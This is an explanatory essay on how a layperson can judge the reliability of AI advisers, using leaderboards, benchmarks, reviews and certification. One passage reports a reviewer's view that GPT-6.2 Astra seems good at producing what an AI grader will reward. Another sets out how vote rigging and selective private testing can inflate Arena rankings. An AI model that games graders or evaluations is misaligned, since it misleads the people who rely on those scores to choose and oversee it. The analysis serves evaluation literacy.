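A track record is useful only if an adviser that answers one question correctly will probably answer similar ones correctly. Even a slight rewording can change whether an AI system gets a question right. Kelly and colleagues built their test to measure this. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group need the same skill and are equally hard, but differ in details such as names, order or layout. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

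The researchers put each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated each model's consistency, meaning how often it would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, 16 answers in all. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on single tries but 29.4 points behind on consistency.

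Small error rates add up when a user needs many right answers in a row, which matters most to someone who plans to rely on a system every day. The tenant, who has one question, is closer to the single-try case. The test also makes models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. People working without tools got about 91 percent of the original questions in these groups right, a lower score than the best models achieved. Kelly and colleagues did not test people's consistency across repeated tries.

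Their most important finding for track records is that failing one question in a group only weakly predicted failing the others. A model that lacks a skill should fail most of the questions in a group that tests it. But for each of the 12 best models, 61 to 85 percent of the groups in which it made any mistake contained just one question that it ever got wrong. The tenant therefore can't reliably find a system's weak spots by trying one example of each kind of question.

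Some wordings are hard for nearly every model. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question at least once. The models got that question wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three questions wrong 11 times in total. A model may also miss a changed detail in a familiar question and answer the usual version instead. The tenant, for example, might have a lodger's agreement rather than a tenancy, so she should vary such details in her test questions and see whether the answers change when they should.

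### From one field to another

People can't test a system on everything, so they generalise from what they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses, using questions from 79 kinds of task.

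For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the researchers could predict the changes from the questions' wording. Inferring one ability from another is sensible with human experts, whose abilities people know something about. Somebody who can do college physics can almost certainly do elementary mathematics. But an AI system's abilities may not be related in the same way.

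Vafa and colleagues give an example in which a more capable system is less useful because its user misjudges what it can do. One system can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus, but not basic calculus. A user tries the first, sees its limits, and gives it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. She tries the second, concludes that it can do any mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, so a third of its answers are wrong.

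The researchers found signs of this in real models. When mistakes mattered little, larger models did better on the questions people would have chosen to give them. When mistakes were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because people had become too confident in them after brief experience. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models have fewer gaps for people to overlook. Yet Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that people's sense of what is easy is still a poor guide to what models do well. Across 19 kinds of simple task, the ones that people found harder tended to be easier for the models. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

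Claude's largest success is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it was found with Claude and runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

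No layperson could judge the mathematics in the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but Lean made the proof checkable within a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof and lists four checks. Experts had already confirmed that Lean's statement of the hypothesis was correct. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independently written programs accepted the proof. A novice still has to trust the experts about the statement, but for the rest she only has to trust many unconnected people who report that a program ran without errors.

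Proving the Riemann hypothesis is the kind of success that Goldman had in mind with the moon landing, because nobody could do it by a lucky guess. It also fits his point that novices can recognise an ability they don't understand. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's guide for human readers was already 265 pages long and still left 13 of the steps it relied on unproved.

The proof is still weak evidence that the system can advise the tenant well about her rent. Housing law is a different field, and a mathematician with a checker that rejects every faulty proof can let the system fail any number of times and keep the one attempt that works. The tenant has no such checker, so she needs a system that is right the first time. A record of the system's best work doesn't show how often that happens.

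An AI's performance on hard problems can differ widely from its performance on everyday questions, such as those about elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on many news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That figure combines all four chatbots, so it doesn't show how Claude compares with the others. But most people would expect questions about current affairs to be far easier than a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years.

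The 36 percent also differs from the zero that States United found a few months earlier. The two tests asked different questions of partly different systems, and they may have counted errors differently. States United counted an answer as accurate if it contained no false statement, even if it left something out. By that standard ChatGPT made no errors, but 89 percent of its answers about who was running for governor omitted at least one candidate, which a voter who wanted the full list would have counted as a failure.

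The tenant should find out which questions a track record covers and what counted as a right answer before she relies on it, even if it is a published third-party score. She would learn more about her AI advisers by checking their answers against twenty recent local rulings on rent and repairs than by seeing one of them prove the Riemann hypothesis.

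## Leaderboards built from public votes

A website called Arena ranks AI systems by the votes of millions of people who have compared them. The tenant could consult it if they don't have an evening to spend on old rulings. Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley.

### From votes to scores

Arena's *FAQ* explains how people vote.

1. A user types any question she likes. The site sends it to two AI models and shows both answers without the models' names.
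2. She votes for the answer she prefers, or calls it a tie.
3. The site then reveals the names. It ignores any vote made after that point.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for rating players from the results of their matches. The scores work like Elo ratings in chess. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, give the formula:

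chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, so A should win 1 ÷ 1.56 of the votes, or 64 percent.

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The site estimates the scores from the votes by choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each model, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*. The site can also compare two models that voters have never compared directly. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, the formula predicts that A would win 76 percent of votes against C.

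Arena set its scale by giving one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, an arbitrary score of 1,114, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. The tenant can therefore use a score of 1,450 to compare a system with others, but not to judge whether it is good enough to rely on.

### What the scores measure

Voters ask the questions, and the scores measure how often they prefer a model's answers. Accuracy influences those preferences, but a big difference in accuracy can produce only a small difference in scores. Suppose one system is right 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent, their errors are independent, and voters always recognise a wrong answer. On 18 percent of questions, only the more accurate system is right, and on 8 percent, only the other is. If voters choose at random on the remaining 74 percent, where both systems are right or both are wrong, the more accurate system wins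 55 percent of votes, a lead of about 35 points.

Real voters miss many errors and also reward polish and agreement. Votes alone can't show how often the preferred answer was correct, because users' questions have no answer key. Arena itself has tested more than 80 models on nonsensical questions to see whether they object or answer as if the questions made sense. The share of clear objections ranged from 2 to 91 percent across models. A voter who hasn't noticed the mistake in her question could easily prefer a model that doesn't object.

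### Adjusting for style

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group, which then ran the site, tried to separate the effect of an answer's content on votes from the effect of its appearance. The group added four features to the calculation: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Each feature gets its own score, much as if it were another player. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the calculation attributes part of those wins to length rather than to the model.

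Length had the largest effect, about eight times that of lists, the next strongest of the four features. The adjustment moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The adjusted ranking is probably a better guide for the tenant, but it can correct too much or too little. LMSYS points out that a worked explanation may make an answer both longer and better, so adjusting for length can remove some credit for real quality. The four features don't include confident tone or flattery, so a model can still gain from those.

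Arena has since found other biases. In May 2026 it began correcting for two that appeared when it turned ordinary chats into contests, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same maker had written the earlier part of the conversation.

### Private tests and unequal data

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (April 2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this had distorted the ranking. Many of them worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the site. They examined 2 million votes and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and that Google had tested 10.

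A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score gains even if the versions are equally good, because the best of 27 scores is probably partly luck, as with the forecasting bots. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by secretly entering the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

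The operators, then called LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the 17-point difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one. They also said any company could test as many versions as the site had room for.

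The two sides disagreed most about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. As LMArena noted, the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in. A rough calculation supports this estimate. If all 50 versions were equally good, luck alone would put the best one about 14 points too high. A gain of 11 points raises a model's expected win rate against an equally good model from 50% to about 52%, which can change the order of only closely ranked models.

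If the versions really differ, the company can gain much more by picking the best. LMArena approves of this because it helps companies find their best models. But the tests find the version that voters like best, which may not be the most accurate one or even the one that the public gets. LMArena said that Meta's ranked Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", that Meta should have made this clearer, and that LMArena would now rank the downloadable version too (quoted in Willison, 2025). A tenant who had chosen Llama 4 for its rank would have been using a different model from the one people voted for.

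Private tests also give companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the questions and votes on the site, while 83 models that anyone can download had together received 29.7 percent. They then trained a small model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a test made from Arena questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that an AI model, not people, had judged the test, so the result may not carry over to real votes. The result still suggests that a company can train a model to do well on the kind of questions Arena's users ask without making it much better at anything else.

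### Dishonest votes and decisive ones

Someone who wants to promote a model can also vote dishonestly. Hiding the models' names makes this harder, but Min and colleagues trained a program to recognise models from their answers. Voting for the favoured model whenever it appears is a slow way to promote it, because the site has more than 190 models and only about 1 percent of contests include any given one.

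The researchers found a faster way to raise a model's rank, which also uses votes between other models. This works because all the scores depend on one another. If the favoured model is in tenth place, a vote against the ninth-placed model lowers that rival's score, whichever model it is compared with. In simulations with about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. The simulations do not show that anyone has rigged the real ranking. The researchers warned the operators in September 2024, and a year later Arena began to discard votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

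Even if every vote is honest, a few can decide which model ranks first. Huang and colleagues searched for small sets of votes whose removal would change the ranking, and found that removing 0.003 percent of the votes (three in every 100,000) could replace the top model. They picked the most influential votes, and removing the same number at random would be far less likely to change the leader. Their result shows that the leading models were almost tied, but removing so few votes would not let a model 100 points behind overtake them. Rankings from MT-bench, a comparison that used expert voters and carefully written questions, were less sensitive to the removal of votes.

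Since November 2025, Arena has published a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, showing the best and worst places the model could hold given the margins of error. Suppose three models score 1,500, 1,494 and 1,470, each with a margin of error of 8 points. The top two could be in either order, so both have a spread of 1 to 2. Within those margins, the third model's score is at most 1,478 and the other two are at least 1,486, so it can only be third.

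### The site's owners and rules today

The operators turned the project into a company in spring 2025 and shortened its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026. That month it raised $150 million in a round led by the investment firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026). In October it raised another $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Arena sells evaluations to AI developers, including companies whose models it ranks, and to other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) puts its revenue from this service at $100 million a year.

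Singh and colleagues called for five reforms. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, and its later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, show how far the company has gone toward adopting them.

| Proposed reform | Arena's rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private versions | No. Arena gives the results to the maker privately |
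| Set a public limit on private versions | No. Makers may test several, as far as capacity allows |
| Retire commercial and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models to voters fairly | Partly. Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, but Arena may adjust this |
| List every retired model | Yes |

Arena has made other changes that address some of the same problems. If a company tested a model privately before releasing it, Arena now marks the score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Those votes can't have influenced the company's choice of version, so they gradually correct for a lucky score. A company that offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they aren't. Companies can still test many versions and not publish the poor results.

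### The case for trusting the votes

Supporters of public voting can point to three advantages. The voters are numerous and varied, and Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes by June 2026. Voters keep asking new questions, so a company can't simply train its model on the answers. They also don't know which company's model wrote which answer, so a famous name can't sway them.

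A crowd can pick the right answer even when most of its members can't tell which one is right. Suppose 20 percent of voters can tell which of two answers about rent is right, and the other 80 percent choose at random. The right answer gets all of the informed votes and half of the rest, or 60 percent.

This works only if the uninformed voters' mistakes cancel out. If 65 percent of them prefer the wrong answer because it reads better, the right answer gets 48 percent of all votes and loses. More votes wouldn't help, because they would only make the 48 percent estimate more precise. Consulting more AI systems that share an error has the same problem.

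The defence is therefore strongest when the people asking can check the answers, as a programmer can by running the code she gets. It is weaker for housing law, because many people who ask about it are novices like the tenant. Hiding the systems' names does remove one bias that the tenant can't avoid at home, where she knows which company made each system.

### Reading the ranking

Suppose one of the tenant's systems leads the other by 100 points. Noise and private testing are unlikely to explain a gap that large, and length and formatting don't explain it if it remains after the adjustment for style. She then has a reason to prefer the leader, especially if she knows nothing else about the two. But the reason is modest, because voters still preferred the other system 36 percent of the time, and many of them were asking about code or essays.

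Even a lead that came entirely from accuracy would leave her with a lot of doubt. In the earlier example, two systems that were right 90 and 80 percent of the time were 35 points apart. On yes-or-no questions they would disagree 26 percent of the time, and the leader would be right in 69 percent of those cases. Part of a real 35-point lead probably comes from style, so the leader's advantage on her question about the rent is likely to be smaller.

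She should treat a gap of 20 points or less as a tie. Voters barely distinguish the two systems at that distance. Chance, a lucky choice among private versions, or a slightly more pleasant style could each explain most of the difference. Arena also counts two systems as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

Since November 2025, Arena has had separate rankings for eight groups of occupations, including one for law and government and one for medicine. Arena sorts questions, not voters, by field, so the legal ranking does not show which system lawyers prefer. Arena also has an "Expert" ranking, based on the most demanding 5.5 percent of questions. People who can ask such questions may be better judges of the answers, though Arena doesn't test what they know.

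These rankings are less precise because they use fewer votes. The Expert ranking has 5.5 percent of the votes, which makes its margin of error about four times as wide, so a score accurate to within 5 points overall may be accurate only to within about 21 there. If a system has a large lead both overall and in the legal ranking, the tenant can be more confident that its lead isn't only due to programming questions. A system that is behind overall but slightly ahead in law may be ahead there by chance.

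She also has to find the entry that matches the model version and reasoning setting she uses, because Arena lists some models at a particular setting, such as "claude-opus-5.5-high".

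## Test scores, reviews and certificates as credentials

A lawyer who advises the tenant about her rent usually needs a licence. Arena's votes aren't a comparable credential for an AI system, because they record only which answer voters liked. Other organisations test AI systems and publish exam results, scores, reviews and certificates. The tenant can use these credentials without knowing any housing law, if she has reason to trust whoever awarded them.

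A lawyer's licence tells a client more than that its holder once passed an exam.

| What the licence tells a client | Nearest equivalent for an AI adviser |
|---|---|
| The lawyer trained in law | Little, since companies keep most details of a model's training private |
| The lawyer passed tests of legal skill | Exam results and benchmark scores, usually for one version |
| The lawyer owes clients a duty of care | No professional duty; what the company owes depends on local law and its terms of use |
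| A regulator can take the licence away | A reviewer can lower a rating, but the company can keep offering the system |

The factors in the last two rows affect reliability as well as compensation. A lawyer who could lose her licence over reckless advice has a reason to admit when she is unsure.

*How should AI knowledge be governed?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast in education. A pupil who thinks a teacher has marked her unfairly can consult another teacher or a textbook, and the teacher is responsible for the mark. AI systems now make the same kind of judgment without certification, peer review or any procedure for appeal. The pupil can still check the textbook, but nobody has to correct the system if the textbook proves her right.

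Most AI credentials therefore cover only tested skill, and they don't always measure that well.

### Professional exams

In 2023 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated American bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, found that this figure relied on people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. He estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile compared with first-time candidates, and about the 48th compared with people who passed. Compared with those who passed, he put it at only about the 15th percentile on the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's work than multiple-choice questions are. GPT-4 is long out of date and its successors are much better, but a percentile is still hard to interpret without knowing who was in the comparison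 group.

An exam pass is also little help in choosing between two good systems. A law licence is informative because most people who know no law don't have one. If both of the tenant's systems would pass the bar exam, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives her no reason to trust one over the other.

Examiners also design their exams for people. They can test a small part of the law because a candidate who knows that part has usually studied the rest. Vafa and colleagues' work suggests that inferring wider knowledge from a small sample is less safe with AI systems.

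### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. Its makers choose an ability, such as legal reasoning, and collect tasks that seem to require it. They run each model on the tasks and mark its answers, usually against an answer key. The score is evidence about legal reasoning only to the extent that the tasks represent it, a property called construct validity.

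In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53 percent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38 percent drew on human exams or other existing material. Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so a reader often can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published without peer review, so these percentages may not apply to the tests cited in this year's advertisements.

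Questions borrowed from human exams can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't show how well a model handles awkward numbers. Legal exams are similarly limited as a guide for the tenant, because the examiner supplies the relevant facts, while the tenant has to work out which facts to mention.

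Another problem is contamination, when test questions or their answers get into a model's training text. Suppose a system would answer 80 percent of new legal questions correctly, but has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100 questions in a test. It will get those 30 right and about 56 of the other 70, for a score of about 86. A rival that would get 84 percent of new questions right, and has memorised none of the answers, will score about 84, so the tenant, going by the scores, would pick the worse system.

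Test questions can end up in a model's training data, and Bean and colleagues consider this contamination likely even when developers act in good faith, because popular tests circulate widely. Models did significantly better on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, than on new questions resembling those problems, probably because of contamination. Developers who keep adjusting their methods to raise a well-known score can also end up with methods that improve the score more than the ability it is meant to measure.

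Test makers can reduce the problem by keeping some questions secret or writing new ones regularly. A layperson can often find out whether they do this, but secrecy stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are good.

She can also look for several tests of the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes this idea from the social sciences. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should show some agreement with each other and less with scores on tests of other abilities. A system that leads on three legal benchmarks is less likely to be ahead only because of one benchmark's quirks. But 43 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reused data from earlier benchmarks, so three results may provide less evidence than three independent tests would.

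### Good scores and poor decisions

Most benchmarks leave out the person who asks for advice. Andrew Bean also led a trial that included that person, reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs translates poorly to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025). It gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models, and the others used whatever source they would normally turn to.

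When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, while people who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent. The models alone chose the right action 56.3 percent of the time, and people using them did so less than 44.2 percent of the time. People with a model did no better on either measure than people without one.

Participants often left out important details and didn't always adopt a model's correct suggestions. The models' scores on standard medical tests didn't predict these failures. All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, but a test that provides all the facts at the start can't show whether they are. The tenant can protect herself a little by asking each system which facts would change its answer.

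### One model with two scores

The software around a model can change its score as much as a new version does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

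The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a "harness" as the software that determines which tools a model can use and what it keeps between requests. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it keep only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The figures for a Google model in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) show a similar gap.

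| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard set-up with 81.2 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra is 20 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon on that set-up, but the two are almost level on the adapted one. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore both advertise truthfully, OpenAI with a perfect score on the adapted set-up and Anthropic with an 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard one.

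OpenAI has an obvious interest in the adapted set-up, but its argument is reasonable. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew long. When OpenAI turned on the two memory settings that it uses in ChatGPT, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. A person who wants to know how well ChatGPT works should prefer a test that runs the model as ChatGPT does.

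The Next Web's headline gives the harness too much credit and the model too little. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 percent with much the same settings, though on a different set of games, so most of the later success must come from better models. ARC Prize treats the standard set-up as a way to compare models under equal conditions, and the adapted one as a way to show what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. It now publishes both, clearly labelled.

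Users could not tell from either score whether they would find GPT-6.2 Astra helpful. Mowshowitz, who collects reactions to new models, reports that most of the feedback was negative. He thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. This is weak evidence, because people with complaints may be more likely to post. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also conceded that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz adds that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will reward. That would be a problem for anyone who chose an adviser using the 17 percent of benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review that used an AI model as a judge.

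### Test firms and the habit of guessing

An independent firm that tests every model itself can at least stop each company from choosing its own test set-up. Artificial Analysis, one of the best-known such firms, combines nine tests into an overall score, the Intelligence Index. A single score is convenient but hides what a system is good at. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's model at the top of the index in October, although the model came first in only four of the nine tests and trailed at least three rivals on office work.

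The index also changes. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 53 points in September. By November the same model had about 57, presumably because the firm had introduced a new version of the index. A reader who compared an old score with a new one could mistake a change in the test for an improvement in the model.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall. The model was also second on accuracy in AA-Omniscience, the firm's test of factual knowledge, but it had a "hallucination rate" of 59 percent there at its maximum effort setting. In October the rate was 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

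*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law. Models can't search the web and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Another AI model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

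A rate of 59 percent means that when the model failed to give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, it gave a partly correct answer or said it didn't know. Because the formula leaves out correct answers, the rate is not the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

The difference matters a lot to someone who can't check the answers. Suppose four systems can each correctly answer 50 of 100 questions and never give partially correct answers. At the four published rates, their results would be as follows.

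| Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Questions declined | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 29.5 | 20.5 | 63% |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 67% |
| 11% | 5.5 | 44.5 | 90% |
| 4% | 2 | 48 | 96% |

All four systems would have the same accuracy score, but a novice could rely on nearly every answer from the last and on fewer than two thirds of the answers from the first. The real contrast is smaller if GPT-6.2 Astra knows more than the Google models. But if it kept guessing at its present rate, it would have to know the answers to about 84 of the 100 questions to match the 90 percent in the third row.

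A system can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question, so the rate isn't enough by itself. Claude 4.5 Haiku, an older small model, had a low rate of 26 percent but answered only 16 percent of the questions correctly. The firm also publishes a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts refusals as zero. In 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. The tenant needs to see accuracy and the hallucination rate together. She should also look for results in law, because Jackson and colleagues found that the leading model depended on the field, with models from three companies leading across the six fields.

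The test only partly resembles her situation. Its questions have short, exact answers, such as names and dates, whereas her chatbot can look up the housing statute and explain it. A tendency to guess would matter more for questions with nothing to look up, such as how the local court usually treats broken heating. In ordinary use, nobody tells the system to stay silent when unsure, so it may guess even more often than in the test.

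### Consumer and child-safety reviews

Consumer organisations test AI tools on questions much closer to the tenant's. In November 2025 the British consumer association Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 everyday questions, on topics such as money, law, health and travel. Its experts' overall scores ranged from 55 percent for Meta AI to 71 percent for the search tool Perplexity. In one question, Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, although the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not point out the mistake.

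A test like this has an advantage over most benchmarks because it uses questions that consumers ask, and people who know the subject mark the answers. But its 40 questions cover several subjects, with only a few on each, so small differences between the tools mean little. A good score on travel advice is also almost no evidence that a tool gives good advice about rent. The companies have also replaced the models since the test.

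Child-safety reviews measure how safe a chatbot is for young users. In January 2026 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, described Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, as among the worst it had assessed. Testers using teenagers' accounts found that it often produced sexual or violent material. Parents have good reason to care about that result, but it doesn't show whether Grok answers legal questions correctly. A chatbot that refused every risky request could earn an excellent safety rating and still misread housing law.

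### Official certification

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to creating a licence. It requires a "conformity assessment" before a company can sell a high-risk AI system, and the system must then carry the CE mark, which already appears on toys and electrical goods in Europe. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, as well as AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices.

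For most of the listed uses, the company assesses its own system. An outside body must take part for some biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, and for products whose own safety laws require outside assessment. The mark therefore often means only that a company has checked its system against the legal requirements and accepted responsibility for the result.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

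The tenant's chatbots probably won't need a certificate even then. The list covers AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not a general chatbot that explains housing law to the public. The Act requires the company to make clear that she is dealing with an AI system, but that doesn't help her choose between two chatbots.

Where certification does apply, it is backed by enforcement, unlike scores and reviews. The authorities can order a company to take a system off the market if it breaks the rules. But certification is less informative about skill than scores and reviews are. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy rather than one pass mark for every system, so two systems of very different quality could both carry the CE mark. Companies must also state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. If the tenant ever had two certified legal advisers to choose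 from, she would learn more from those figures than from the mark, provided that both companies had measured accuracy in the same way.

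## The interests of those who build and rate AI advisers

A company that measures the accuracy of its own product has a reason to report a high figure. Goldman lists such interests as his fourth source of evidence. If a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the rival, and no other basis for choosing, Goldman thinks she may place more trust in the rival.

An expert with an interest can mislead people without lying. Goldman's example is a witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire. Her reputation with them depends on how strongly she testifies in the present trial, and this may distort her opinion even if it is sincere.

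He also cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. In it, 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies' researchers may still have been right, because companies may mostly pay for studies of drugs that already look promising. But since 95 percent of company-sponsored studies avoided an unfavourable conclusion, a reader learns little when another does the same, and would learn much more from an unfavourable one.

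Suppose one of the tenant's two systems is the assistant in her letting agent's app. The agent works for the landlord and gains if the tenant keeps paying. She should therefore discount the assistant's answer if it told her not to withhold the rent, but give it extra weight if it told her that she may.

### What a maker can gain from an answer

The makers of general chatbots gain nothing from either answer to this tenant's question about rent. They have other interests, each of which affects some questions more than others.

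Advertising in AI products is growing quickly. In May 2025, Google put ads in the desktop version of AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). By the end of August, they were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

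OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads don't influence answers, that it labels them and keeps them separate, and that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. It also rules out ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a design in which one system writes the reply while another reads the conversation and picks the ads.

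If the design works as OpenAI describes it, an advertiser can't pay to put a sentence in the tenant's answer. Advertising could still influence answers more slowly, since a company that earns part of its revenue from ads could train its model to steer conversations towards shopping. This is a possibility rather than a finding, but an outsider can't rule it out.

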